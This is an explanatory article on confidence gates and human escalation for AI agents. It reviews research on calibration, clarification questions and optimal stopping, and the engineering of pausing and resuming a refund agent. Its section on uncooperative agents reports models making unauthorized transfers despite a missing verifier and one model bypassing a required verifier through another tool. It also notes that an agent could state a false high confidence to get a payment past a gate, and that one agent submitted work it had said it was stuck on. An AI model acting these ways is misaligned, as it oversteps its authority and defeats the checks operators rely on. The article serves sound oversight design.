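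Models respond even less to stated penalties when they also have to judge their own accuracy. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) offered models one point for a right answer, nothing for abstaining and a penalty for a wrong answer, which they varied from 0.1 to 100 points. At 100, a model should answer only if it is at least 99% sure, but the models still answered almost every question, even in a very difficult set where they were mostly wrong. Telling them to use their confidence when deciding made almost no difference. On that difficult set, with penalties of 10 or more, GPT-5-mini's choices were consistent with its stated confidence only 26% of the time.

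Small models may respond to the wording of a request and ignore the number in it. Moon (2026) tested 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*. At a stated threshold of 75%, adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, however, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points. An operator who saw the rate jump to 91% might well have concluded that the models were following the threshold.

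Moon also gave the models both the threshold and the probability that a proposed answer was right, so they only had to compare two numbers. The models averaged 0.037 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly. A model that understood the rule but responded gradually could score as low as 0.22, but 0.037 is hardly any response. Larger models do better. In earlier work that Moon cites, they abstained more as the stated threshold rose, though GPT-4o still abstained on 47% of questions at a threshold of only 10%.

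### Training a model to escalate

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju got their best results by fine-tuning Qwen3.5-9B, which means training it further on examples. Each example showed the model how to work out the error rate from the accuracy in the hint, multiply it by the cost ratio and escalate if the result was more than 1. For instance, an accuracy of 70% and a cost ratio of 4 give 0.30 × 4 = 1.2, so the model should escalate.

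The researchers trained the model on bookings, loans and Wikipedia comments, and tested it on those three subjects and on films. For each of the four subjects, they tried three ways of describing the costs. The model made the right choice every time in 11 of the 12 combinations and 98.3% of the time in the other. It did as well on films, which it had not seen in training, as on the other subjects.

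When the researchers removed the hint, the share of right choices fell to about 84% on bookings and loans. The model still followed the procedure it had learned, but it made up the accuracy figure, usually one between 75% and 85%. For most of the six cost ratios tested, any figure in that range leads to the same choice. The model acts at a ratio of 2, where the threshold is 50%, and escalates at ratios of 8 to 50, where the threshold is at least 87.5%. It could therefore make many right choices without telling one case from another. At a ratio of 4, where the threshold is 75%, it was right only 48% to 68% of the time.

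So the 100% result shows that a model can learn to apply a cost rule to a number it is given. The refund agent's difficulty is that nobody tells it that it has a 70% chance of being right about the coat. If the retailer had a reliable figure for each claim, it could compare that figure with a threshold in a single line of ordinary code, without the model.

It is also unclear how well the training carries over to new cost ratios, since the tests used the same six as the training. Moon trained a 7-billion-parameter model with thresholds stated in the prompt and found that it did not consistently follow unfamiliar thresholds, and that one extra line in the prompt made it stop abstaining.

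Rewards and penalties can produce an even cruder policy. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model with 1.5 billion parameters was trained on school mathematics problems, scoring 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a penalty for a wrong answer. When it answered, it was right about 70% of the time, so answering every problem would give an average score of zero at a penalty of 2.34 (0.70/0.30). With a quarter of that penalty, the trained model abstained on 1% to 3% of new problems. With four times the penalty, it abstained on at least 99%, including every problem that it had solved eight times out of eight before training. The model had learned whether answering raised its score on average, which doesn't help it choose which problems to answer.

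### Newer models

None of the models that DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested was a frontier model by late 2026. Tests of newer models mostly measure whether a model declines to answer a question, which is a simpler decision than whether to hand a task to a person. These tests show similar differences between models.

*Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) gave eight models multiple-choice questions on Arctic science and allowed them to abstain. When the right answer was among the options, abstention rates ranged from 0% to 63%, with the Gemini models at about 6%, the Claude models at 36% to 49%, and ChatGPT Astra the highest. When the researchers replaced the right answer with a wrong one, abstention rose by an average of only 5 percentage points, and the increase was statistically significant for just two models, Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. Abstention therefore depended far more on the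 model than on whether a right answer was available.

*Commit or Abstain?* (2026) tested models on legal questions from which the researchers had removed the correct holding, meaning the court's ruling on the point at issue. Claude Haiku 5.5 picked a wrong holding 81% of the time, GPT-6 Luna 67% and Gemini 3.8 Flash 38%. The test also included four "decision models", which give a probability for each option so that a user can set a threshold for abstaining. With thresholds set so that they abstained on answerable questions as often as the language models did, two of the decision models recognized more of the unanswerable questions than any language model except Gemini. Gemini, deciding for itself when to abstain, recognized 62% of them, compared with 58% for one of the best decision models. An outside threshold is easier to adjust, but it won't always beat a good model's own judgment.

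### Moving the decision outside

A model's stated confidence may be useful even when the model doesn't act on it. Wang and colleagues had a program apply the correct threshold for the penalty to each model's stated confidence. On the difficult questions with high penalties, this improved the scores of all ten models. GPT-5-nano's score, adjusted for the size of the penalty, rose from −0.69 to almost zero. But every score was still negative, whereas abstaining on every question would have scored zero. The models' stated confidence was much too high, and the program couldn't correct it.

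A program can learn from past outcomes to correct the confidence scores, but only for similar cases. Moon recalibrated models' confidence on one collection of trivia questions and used the recalibrated scores to set thresholds on another. At a threshold of 75%, this worked worse than letting the models choose between an answer and "I abstain".

*Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents* (Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate outside the agent that adjusts its threshold as it runs. After the agent drafts an answer, the system estimates the chance that help would improve it, as in learning to defer, and asks for help if the estimate reaches the threshold. It also asks at random on a small share of the remaining cases. If one of these random checks shows that help would have improved the answer, the system lowers the threshold so that it asks more often. If it asks because the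 estimate reached the threshold and the help proves useful, it raises the threshold slightly. Over time, these adjustments keep the share of useful help that the agent misses close to a limit set by the operator.

They compared this gate with letting Gemini 2.5 Flash decide for itself when to ask, using tasks in medical diagnosis, database queries, household planning and mathematics. The gate asked for help substantially less often and missed about as many or fewer of the cases where help mattered. In the database task the help came from a program, so the results are only partly about asking people. With the random checks, the refund retailer would also have to review some claims that look sound, much as in the audit of lost-parcel claims.

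### Doubt about what the user wants

Suppose a customer writes that her coat is too small and asks the retailer to "sort it out". The agent can be almost certain how to issue a refund and how to send a larger coat, but her message doesn't specify which she wants. A human reviewer wouldn't know either, so the agent has to ask her. The system couldn't determine from a low confidence score whom to ask.

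In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026), the model scores its confidence in the next action and how incomplete the request seems at each step. If the incompleteness score reaches a threshold, a program makes the agent ask for clarification. Matsnev tested this with five models on shopping and household tasks, half of which lacked important details. The test measured F1, which is high only if the agent asks about most of the incomplete requests and few of the complete ones. On the household tasks, average F1 was 73% higher than with a single confidence score, and 36% higher than with a single score that the agent could look back on in later steps. If only one request in twenty were incomplete, instead of half, a larger share of the agent's questions would be unnecessary.

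*Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents*, by Suri, Mathur and colleagues, makes the same distinction for each detail of a tool call, such as the "refund" or "exchange" field in the coat example. A missing detail is worth asking about only if it could change what the agent does. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) bases its test of agents on this principle, calculating how much each missing fact could change the best decision. The agent may also be able to find the fact itself. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) uses the number of failed searches to work out whether an agent with nothing else left to do should search again or ask.

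Coding agents often go ahead without the facts they need. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, took 300 database and software tasks and made three to five necessary details in each missing, ambiguous or contradictory. Agents could ask a simulated colleague, a language model that gave out a detail only in response to a question about it. The table gives the share of tasks that each agent completed in at least one of three attempts:

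| Model | Database, all details given | Database, agent must ask | Software, all details given | Software, agent must ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 67.3% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 67.3% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 84.7% | 5.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 69.1% | 9.4% |

These completion rates understate the agents' judgment because an agent had to resolve every problem to pass. An agent with a 60% chance of resolving each of four problems would resolve all four only 13% of the time. On the database tasks, Claude resolved 61% of the problems and GPT-5.3-Codex 14%. A human colleague might also have answered a vague question that the simulated one dismissed as irrelevant.

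Agents usually had to start work before they could see what was missing. Claude found 61% of the problems in the database tasks when it could explore the database, but only 11% from the written request alone. Asking all the questions at the start would therefore miss most of the problems. In 45% of one class of its failures, Claude wrote that it was stuck but submitted its work anyway.

Trinh and colleagues also trained a 32-billion-parameter model with a reward for each useful question and a smaller penalty for each useless one. It asked better questions and completed more tasks, and training on database tasks also helped with software tasks. The evaluation used only 30 tasks of each kind. Unlike the penalty in *Honesty Is a Race*, this reward depended on what the agent asked about, so the agent would not have earned the most by asking about everything or nothing.

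Another approach is to have one agent look for missing information and another do the work. Edwards and Schuster (2026) tested this in *Ask or Assume?* with a system built on Claude Sonnet 4.5. It completed 69.4% of a set of incompletely described software repairs, compared with 61.2% for a single agent. Newer models still have trouble with larger projects. In *SWE-Clar* (2026), nine frontier models built software from real freelance job postings with incomplete requirements. Asking questions improved their results, but they still did worse than with complete requirements.

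### When the agent does not cooperate

An agent that decides when to ask can also fail to ask when its instructions require it. *AgentAbstain* (2026) gives examples from simulated tasks. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 made unauthorized $500 transfers after acknowledging that a required verifier was missing. Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other.

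An outside gate prevents this only for actions that must pass through it. In another of these tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 got around a required verifier by using a different tool. An agent with a second way to make payments could get around a confidence gate the same way.

The refund retailer can rely less on the agent's cooperation by keeping the payment credentials in a separate program. The agent sends that program a proposed refund, and the program pays only if the confidence score meets the threshold or a reviewer approves. But if the score is just a percentage that the model states, the agent can still get past the gate by stating a high one, either from overconfidence or to get the payment through. The program should also take the order and tracking record directly from the retailer's systems, because a reviewer who sees only the agent's summary may approve a refund because of something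 the agent got wrong or left out.

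## Confidence over a task of many steps

Suppose a complicated refund claim takes the agent 20 steps, and its gates work well enough that each step is right 98% of the time. If errors are independent and any one of them makes the outcome wrong, the agent settles 0.98^20, or about 67%, of these claims correctly. To get 95% of them right, it would need to be about 99.7% accurate at each step.

Needless escalations add up in the same way. A gate that wrongly stops 5% of correct steps would, over 20 steps, interrupt about 64% of the claims in which the agent makes no mistake.

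### How errors combine

An agent's errors are rarely independent, since opening the wrong order can spoil every later step. If each claim takes 20 steps and each step has a 2% error rate, the agent gets 98% of claims right when all the errors fall on the same claims, but only 60% when no claim has more than one error. An operator who knows only the accuracy of each step can't tell where in that range the agent falls.

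Lin and colleagues give the exact relation for two steps. If the steps are right with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their outcomes, then

P(both right) = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is the answer for independent steps. A positive correlation raises it and a negative one lowers it.

An agent's confidence scores can be perfectly calibrated at each step without being calibrated over the trajectory, the whole sequence of steps it takes on one task. Lin and colleagues imagine an agent whose two steps both depend on one toss of a fair coin. Each step succeeds half the time and the agent always gives a score of 0.5, so it is perfectly calibrated on both. Multiplying the scores gives a 25% chance of completing the task. But if both steps succeed on heads, the agent completes the task half the time, and if the first succeeds on heads and the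 second on tails, it never does.

Multiplying the steps' probabilities gives the probability that the whole task is right if each factor is the chance that a step is right given that all earlier steps were right. An agent that hasn't noticed it opened the wrong order can't supply that number.

Lin and colleagues found that multiplying scores across steps can underestimate or overestimate the chance that a whole run is correct. In ALFWorld, the household game from the *ReDAct* tests, errors tended to fall in the same runs. With one model, multiplying the average accuracy of each of the first 20 steps predicted that 49% of runs would be free of errors up to that point, but 62% were. Multiplying a model's own confidence scores can give far too high a figure, because overconfidence compounds. On chains of four questions, expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.16 to 0.20 for single questions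 to between 0.36 and 0.53 for whole chains.

### Estimating success while the task runs

A system can ask the agent at each step how likely it is to complete the whole task, instead of multiplying step scores. Lin and colleagues consider these estimates calibrated if they match the actual success rates at each checkpoint separately. For example, of the runs in which the agent gives a 70% chance of success after step 10, 70% should succeed, and the same should hold after step 30.

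They tested this with four models. Two answered questions by looking up articles, with a limit of six steps. Two smaller ones played ALFWorld with a limit of 50. The table shows the average stated chance of success minus the actual success rate of the runs that got that far:

| Model and task | Success rate | Gap, early steps | Gap, late steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, questions | 66% | −0.10 | +0.29 |
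| Gemini 3.1 Pro, questions | 72% | +0.25 | +0.61 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, household game | 51% | −0.12 | +0.42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, household game | 32% | +0.30 | +0.83 |

All four models were much too confident late in a run, though Gemini's late figure comes from only 13 checkpoints. A likely reason for this overconfidence is that easy runs finish early, so most runs still active near the limit are going badly, and the models don't lower their estimates enough.

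Pooling all the checkpoints can completely hide a shift from underconfidence to overconfidence during a task. Qwen2.5-32B's pooled ECE of 0.125 combined early estimates that were too low with late ones that were too high. A standard recalibration fitted to all the checkpoints cut the pooled ECE to 0.028 but left the late overconfidence almost unchanged. Lin and colleagues recommend reporting the calibration gap, with its sign, for each stage of the task.

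They also compared the models' estimates with a baseline that predicts success from the step number alone. In the household game, the step number was a much better predictor, with an AUROC of 0.76 against 0.53 for Qwen3.5-9B's own estimate, and 0.77 against 0.29 for Llama's, which tended to be higher in runs that failed. On the questions, most runs were so short that the step number was of little use. Gemini's estimate ranked runs better than the step number there, while Qwen2.5-32B's small lead could have been chance. Counting steps takes almost no computation, so an operator should check that a confidence score predicts success better than the step number before using it in a gate.

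The models' confidence in single actions followed a different pattern. In the household game it was too low on average at every stage, but at the first wrong step confidence averaged 0.86 for Qwen3.5-9B and 0.84 for Llama. That error came about a third of the way through the run for Qwen and a fifth for Llama. In about 60% of the runs with an error, the agent later got back to where it had been, but it completed the task in at most 10% of them. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the steps used up in undoing the error. The long runs come from one simulated game and small open models, so frontier agents may recover better.

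Larger models don't seem to predict their failures early either, at least in research tasks. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Last Step Matters*, ran five open models with 27 billion to a trillion parameters on questions that required an average of 14 to 32 steps, mostly web searches. When the agent had finished, its stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.85. Halfway through, neither stated confidence nor any measure based on token probabilities exceeded 0.60, and all were still below 0.70 at 90% of the way through.

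Their explanation is that agents often abandon one line of search for another, so early confidence concerns a path the agent doesn't finish. On the set with the longest tasks, agents switched at least once in 87% of runs. In one example, the agent had to identify a headmaster who taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. Its confidence fell from 70% to 55% over the first four searches, then rose to 85% when it opened the right man's biography. A 60% threshold would have escalated the fourth search, one step before the agent found him.

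Li and colleagues recommend letting the agent finish and restarting it if its final confidence is low, which worked better in their experiments than intervening along the way. This suits an agent that only reads, but a refund agent can't start again after it has paid someone.

### Which steps deserve a gate

Even an accurate prediction of failure doesn't show that intervening will help. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to predict from an agent's steps whether its run would fail. On new tasks the predictor had an AUROC of 0.94. When the predicted chance of failure passed 0.6, the system either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or carried out the action and added a warning.

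On questions that needed several facts, even the best of these interventions lowered the success rate of the agent MiniMax-M2.1 from 64% to 38.5%, and GLM-4.7 did not improve. In ALFWorld, the best version raised Qwen-3-8B's success rate from 5.8% to 8.6%.

Sethi's calculation of corrections and harms applies to whole runs too. If p is the failure rate without intervention, r the share of failures rescued and d the share of successes derailed, success improves when

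p > d / (r + d)

In a pilot of 50 ALFWorld tasks, r was about 12% and d about 56%, so stepping in would help only if the agent failed more than 82% of the time, and it failed 89%. A reviewer who supplies a correct answer should rescue more runs and derail fewer than a bare warning would, but the operator still has to measure both rates.

Lin and colleagues describe the intervention advantage, which a gate should ideally estimate. It is the expected value of the outcome if someone intervenes now, minus its expected value if the agent continues. Two runs can be equally likely to fail and still differ greatly on this measure, for example if one agent might open the wrong file, which it can close, and the other might email the wrong person, which it can't undo.

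Suppose the refund agent is 70% sure which of two records contains a tracking number. A wrong guess only means one more look-up, so a $5 review would be a waste. Later, the agent is about to send $400 to a bank account and is 98% sure the account is right. If a mistaken payment can't be recovered, the expected loss is 2% of $400, or $8, so a $5 review is worthwhile even though the agent is far more confident than it was about the records.

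The cost of the same mistake also changes during the task. If the agent opens the wrong order, the mistake costs almost nothing to fix before the payment and perhaps $400 afterwards. A reviewer who checks the payment against the customer's message and the order can catch the mistake whichever step it came from. So the first place to put a gate is immediately before an action that the agent can't undo. By then, the agent has also gathered most of its evidence.

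Most look-ups need no gate, but an earlier gate makes sense when a choice determines a lot of later work and nothing that follows is likely to expose a mistake. If two customers have the same name, for instance, the agent might ask which one wrote before taking thirty steps in the wrong account.

The intervention advantage is hard to measure because nobody sees both what happened and what would have happened with a different decision. An operator can estimate it for a kind of step by escalating a random share of cases at that step and comparing their outcomes with the rest. That takes many tasks, so most systems use the chance of failure instead.

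### Escalation as a stopping problem

Once the designer has chosen the points where an agent may ask for help, the agent must still decide whether to ask now or wait for more evidence. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) treats this as an optimal-stopping problem. At each step, a small model can hand its task permanently to a stronger one, or continue and face the same choice at the next step.

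The system keeps an estimate, B, of the chance that the small model's finished answer will be right. B starts at the model's usual success rate and changes with each new piece of evidence, such as the token probabilities. If the usual success rate is 60%, the odds of success start at 1.5 to 1. A low-confidence step that is twice as common in failing runs as in successful ones halves the odds to 0.75 to 1, so B falls to 43%. A second such step lowers it to 27%. The update assumes that, among runs with the same outcome, the evidence at each step is independent of the evidence at the others. Shaikh acknowledges that this is false for real models.

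Let T be the number of steps, κ the cost of each further step, γ the cost of handing over, L the cost of a wrong answer and q the chance that the helper is right. At step t, finishing alone has an expected cost of (T − t)κ + (1 − B)L, and handing over costs γ + (1 − q)L. Handing over is cheaper when

B < q − γ/L + (T − t)κ/L

At the last step the final term disappears, and the threshold is the same as the earlier one for a fallible reviewer, h − c_l/c_w, written in different notation. The threshold is higher earlier in the task because handing over also saves the cost of the remaining steps.

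But this rule compares handing over only with finishing the task alone, when the agent could also take one more step and then decide with better evidence. To find the best thresholds, Shaikh starts at the last step and works backwards, comparing the cost of handing over at each step with the expected cost of continuing and choosing well from then on.

The two methods gave very different thresholds in a simulation with 40 steps. Under the simple rule, the threshold started at 0.83 and fell gradually to 0.75. The best threshold stayed between 0.02 and 0.08 until the last step, then jumped to 0.75. Since each step cost little and brought new evidence, the model did best to continue unless it was almost certain to fail. When Shaikh made each step ten times as expensive, the best threshold was close to 1 for the first half of the task, because handing over at once cost less than running all the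 remaining steps. It then dropped to about 0.20 near step 37 and rose again.

In the first simulation, the best schedule got 96.0% of answers right and handed over 40% of cases. The simple rule handed over 62% of cases at the first step and got 93.4% right at a higher cost. A single fixed threshold, tuned in advance, reached 95.8% at the same cost as the best schedule, so most of the benefit came from choosing a sensible threshold, and changing it over time added very little.

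Misleading evidence did more harm than a constant threshold. When 30% of the failing cases produced the same evidence as successful ones, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%. The share of cases handed over also fell, from 47% to 37%, even though more cases needed to be handed over.

Shaikh then tried a fixed threshold on 257 short programming tasks, using a 1.5-billion-parameter model that could hand over to a 7-billion-parameter one. The small model solved 62.3% alone and the larger one 80.9%. The running estimate had an AUROC of 0.51 at the start of an answer and 0.76 at the end. Even so, the system solved 74.7% of the tasks while handing over 37% of them, on average 29% of the way through. The two models together generated slightly fewer tokens than the small model alone. A system that let the small model finish before deciding solved 75.0%, but used 41% more tokens than the small model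 alone.

The count overstates these savings because it treats tokens from the larger model as no more expensive than tokens from the smaller one. The larger model also started each task from scratch, so the test didn't measure what taking over half-finished work would require. The larger model failed on 43 of the 97 tasks that the smaller one got wrong, which limited how much its help could achieve.

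The calculation assumes that continuing uses only computation and that waiting never makes the eventual help less useful. Lin and colleagues point out that help is most useful before an agent commits to something irreversible. If the refund agent will pay at step 12 of 20, it has to ask before step 12, so the threshold should rise sharply there rather than at the end of the task.

### LEASH: handing over during computer tasks

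*LEASH* (Wang, Oh and colleagues, 2026) tested escalation with agents that operate a desktop computer from screenshots. Four open models did the work by default and could hand over to Claude Opus 5. Opus 5 also divided each task into subgoals at the start and checked whether the agent had met them.

The confidence score comes from the small model's internal activations. The system stores activations from a set of practice tasks, grouped by success and failure, and measures whether a new state is closer to the successes or to the failures. It calculates a score after the small model reads the task and again after each action. If a score is above its limit, Opus 5 receives the instructions, the current screenshot and the recent steps, and takes over for the rest of the task.

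Wang and colleagues set the limit from the highest score in each practice task, because a single high score triggers a handover. To hand over 30% of tasks, for instance, they would set the limit at the value that 30% of these highest scores exceed. If they set it at the value that 30% of individual step scores exceed, far more tasks would be handed over. Any gate that checks every step needs a similar adjustment.

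They compared LEASH with handing over the same share of tasks at random:

| Small model | Tasks handed over | Success alone | Success, random handover | Success, LEASH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EvoCUA-8B | 45% | 42.4% | 60.0% | 67.2% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 64% | 37.4% | 61.7% | 73.7% |
| Nemotron-3 | 43% | 45.0% | 55.4% | 66.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51% | 51.9% | 63.3% | 69.9% |

Opus 5 alone succeeded on 72.9% of tasks at a cost of $0.51 each. With Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, LEASH did about as well for $0.41.

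With Qwen3.5-35B-A3B as the small model, only about half of LEASH's 12-point lead over random handover came from choosing which tasks to hand over and when. The rest came from monitoring after the handover. The small model continues to follow the task, and every third step the system scores the small model's activations again. If the score is high, Opus 5 has to reconsider its next action with more reasoning. Without this monitoring, LEASH succeeded on 67.9% of tasks.

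The scores were modest. In the two models with published comparisons, AUROC fell from 0.75 before the task to 0.61 during it for one, and from 0.60 to 0.58 for the other. The timing of handovers still made some difference. On the tasks that LEASH handed over most often, it succeeded 64.6% of the time, compared with 60.4% when the researchers shuffled the handover times, and it cost 15% less.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their score estimates the chance that the small model will fail, not the benefit of handing over. The gate used during the task also acts after the agent has taken the doubtful action. That is often good enough when the agent has opened the wrong menu, but a gate on payments has to score each payment before the agent makes it.

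### When the helper is a person

Shaikh's system and LEASH both hand over to stronger models. Handing over to a human reviewer instead changes several terms in the stopping calculation, starting with the relative costs. If each of the refund agent's steps costs two cents and ten remain, handing over saves 20 cents of computing. If a wrong decision costs $100, that saving raises the threshold by only 0.002, so saving computation is no reason to ask a person early.

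Asking can also cost more later in a task, because the reviewer has more history to read. In the refund example, a six-minute review costs $5. If the agent asks after forty steps and the review takes 18 minutes because of the longer history, it costs $15. With reviewers who are right 97% of the time, the threshold then falls from 0.92 to 0.82. The agent would act alone on a decision with a 15% chance of being wrong, only because the review takes longer. Asking earlier would mean less reading, but the agent would have less information for judging whether it needed help.

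A person also usually answers one question and returns the task to the agent, whereas Opus 5 in LEASH finishes the task itself. Suppose a reviewer correctly resolves the refund agent's doubt and ten steps remain, each with an independent 98% chance of being right. The agent still has only an 82% chance of completing the task without an error. If it gets stuck again, it has to ask again, and a different reviewer may have to read the history from the start. The system of Piatrashyn and colleagues is closer to human review, because the larger model chooses a single action and the small model then resumes.

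Reviewers are also slower and may have other cases waiting. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* models experts with a limited queue, so the system can't ask when the queue is full. In its simulations, accounting for the queue didn't help when the experts answered each question before the next one arrived, but it became essential once they were slower. An agent on a long task may have to ask well before an irreversible step to get an answer in time, even if one more look-up might have resolved its uncertainty.

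Neither Shaikh nor Wang and colleagues measured how long a person needs to pick up a half-finished task, and that time could determine where a gate belongs. The retailer could measure it by giving reviewers the same kinds of claim after five, fifteen and thirty steps, and recording how long they take and how often they are right.

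## How the task pauses, asks and continues

In the claim about the missing coat, the agent's proposal to refuse the refund has a confidence score of 0.50. Suppose the coat cost $180 and the agent makes this proposal on a Friday afternoon. The program around the model has to stop the refusal, save the half-finished task, ask a reviewer a clear question and resume the task, perhaps on Monday. Most of this is ordinary software engineering, but mistakes can cause the program to pay a customer twice or carry out an action that the reviewer rejected.

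### From proposal to payment

Suppose the agent settles claims with a single tool, `settle_claim`, which takes an order number, a decision, an amount and an account. The gate belongs right before this tool runs. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* similarly recommends that developers using its Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agents, place validation next to the tool that has the side effect. Checks attached to an agent don't run everywhere. Input checks, for instance, run only for the first agent in a chain.

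In outline, the program does this:

```
when the agent proposes an action:
    key = task_id + step_number
    score = confidence(action)
    if score >= threshold and no hard rule applies:
        run(action, key)
    else:
        save(task_id, agent_state, action, score, facts, key)
        send a request to a reviewer
        stop

when a reviewer answers:
    load the task and mark it as answered, in one operation
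    if the reviewer saw a different action: discard the answer, ask again
    if the reviewer rejects: give the agent the reason, let it propose again
    if the relevant facts have changed: ask again, showing the change
    run(the approved or edited action, key)
    give the result to the agent and let it continue
```

In the coat claim, the program saves the conversation, the records the agent has read, the proposed refusal and its confidence score. It can then shut the agent down, so waiting over the weekend uses almost no computing power. On Monday, the reviewer calls the depot and changes "refuse" to "refund". The program then pays the $180 and the agent finishes the claim.

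The saved state contains whatever the application gave the agent, so OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop* advises developers to keep secrets out of it. The developer may also release a new version of the agent during a long wait. OpenAI recommends saving a version number with the state and keeping the old version installed to finish old tasks.

### What the reviewer receives

A request for the coat claim might look like this:

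| Part of the request | Content |
|---|---|
| Proposed action | Refuse the refund of $180 on order 4417 |
| Evidence | The customer's message, the order, and a tracking record that shows a delivery without a signature |
| Alternatives | Refund $180 to the original card; send another coat |
| Reason for escalation | Score 0.50, threshold 0.90; nothing confirms who received the parcel |
| Consequence of a mistake | The customer loses $180 and may not order again |

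The program can fill in the score and the threshold, but the reviewer also needs the remark about the missing confirmation to know that the depot is the place to check. That remark has to come from the model or from a written rule, and a model can give a plausible reason that has little to do with its low score.

AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* warns that review becomes a formality if the reviewer sees only the proposed action. It recommends saving the full context, including the agent's reasoning and sources, before notifying anyone, and highlighting the facts that matter for the decision. For cybersecurity work, OpenAI advises sending the exact action and only the context needed to judge it. A retailer can do both by sending a short request that links to the full record, though the way the request presents the case may sway the reviewer.

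### Approve, edit, reject or respond

LangChain, the company behind the agent framework LangGraph, supplies a ready-made review component. According to LangChain's *Human-in-the-loop*, a reviewer can approve the action, edit it before it runs, reject it with feedback, or respond in place of the tool. The coat reviewer would edit the decision from "refuse" to "refund".

"Respond" is meant for tools that ask a person a question, such as "Which of these two customers wrote to us?" The model receives the reviewer's text as a successful result from the tool. If a reviewer used it to write "No, don't pay this" about a pending refund, the model might think the payment had gone through. LangChain therefore tells developers not to use "respond" for refusals. It also recommends keeping edits to a proposed action small, because large changes can lead the model to reconsider its approach and call the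 tool again.

OpenAI's SDK lets a reviewer approve or reject an action and, after a rejection, send the model an optional message. The reviewer would reject the agent's proposed refusal and write that the driver left the parcel at the wrong building, so the customer should get $180. The agent then proposes the refund, which goes through the gate as a new action. If the score is still low, the reviewer gets a second request, this time to approve the refund she has just told the agent to make. The retailer can avoid this by saving her instruction as an approval for that exact refund.

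### Code that runs twice

A program that resumes a task may repeat work it did before the pause. LangChain explains that LangGraph divides an agent's work into blocks called nodes, and pauses by stopping the current node partway through. When the answer arrives, the node starts again from its first line. If the node emailed the customer that someone was looking into her claim before it paused, she gets the same email again on Monday. LangChain advises putting such actions after the pause or in a separate node, or making them idempotent, meaning that doing them twice has the same effect as doing them once.

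The program can also pay twice after the reviewer has answered. Suppose it sends the $180 and the connection fails before a confirmation arrives. The program doesn't have a record of whether the payment went through, so it may pay twice if it tries again, and the customer may get nothing if it gives up.

The usual remedy is to send the payment request with a key used for only that payment. The payment company Stripe saves the result under the key, so a retry with the same key doesn't create a second payment. A new random key for each attempt would give no protection, so useworkflow.dev's *Idempotency* recommends using the step's permanent ID.

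According to Stripe's *Idempotent requests*, the older version of its interface may delete these keys after 24 hours, and a later request with the same key then counts as new. The 24 hours start when Stripe first receives the key, so a weekend spent waiting for the reviewer does no harm. But if the connection fails during a payment on Friday evening and the program retries it on Monday, the customer could be charged twice. Stripe's *Advanced error handling* tells developers to stop retrying after 24 hours and find out what happened to the original request. Cloudflare's *Rules of Workflows* also recommends checking with the payment service whether the charge already exists before making it, which doesn't depend on a key.

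A confidence gate can discard a reviewer's answer if the program repeats the check when the task resumes. LangChain lets a developer supply a test that determines whether a tool call needs review, and the program runs that test again on resumption. If the second run finds that no review is needed, the tool runs even if the reviewer rejected the call.

Suppose a task pauses for review when its confidence score, the share of ten samples that support a proposal, is below 0.90, and each sample has a 0.8 probability of supporting it. The first ten samples might give a score of 0.8, so the task pauses and the reviewer rejects the action. If the test draws ten new samples when the task resumes, the score has about a 38% chance of reaching 0.90, which would let the rejected action go ahead. The developer therefore has to compute the score once, save it with the tool call, and have the test look it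 up.

### Facts that change during the wait

The coat may turn up on Saturday, or another employee may refund it by phone. Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem, in which a fact changes after someone checks it and the program acts on the old one. This can happen quickly. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, cites a study of ten open-source browser agents in which web pages could change between an agent's plan and its click.

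*Mind the Gap* (2025) tested three remedies for errors that arise when data changes between a language-model agent's check and its action. They were to rewrite the user's request to tell the agent to confirm the current facts immediately before acting, to monitor the relevant data for changes, and to combine the tool that checks with the tool that acts. Across 66 tasks, the three together reduced the share of runs with this flaw from 12% to 8%. If each task ran once, that is a drop from about eight flawed runs to about five, which is weak evidence of a modest improvement.

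The retailer can build the check into the payment program so that it doesn't depend on the model following an instruction. Before refunding the coat, the program looks up whether anyone has already refunded the order, whether the parcel has arrived and whether the card is still valid. If any of these has changed, it returns the claim to the reviewer and points out the change. It shouldn't compare every stored detail, because a change to the customer's newsletter settings would then cancel the approval. Something could still change in the short time between the check and the payment. A payment system that refuses a second refund on the same order prevents one of the worst errors this could cause.

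Some ways of resuming a task make it more likely to rely on outdated facts. In Cloudflare's Code Mode, the model writes a short program that calls tools. The system stops the program when it reaches an action that needs approval, then runs it again from the start once the action is approved. Cloudflare's *How Code Mode works* explains that calls which finished earlier return their recorded results. This prevents a second email, but it also means that the program uses Friday's tracking record on Monday. A developer can set a look-up to run again, but a different result may change the program's later calls, and if those no longer match the record, the system ends the run with an error. A check inside the payment tool avoids this problem.

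### An approval that reaches the wrong action

When a reviewer approves a $180 refund to a customer's card, she approves only that amount to that card. The action can change after she sees it, for example if the model generates the tool call again when the task resumes or another program alters the saved task.

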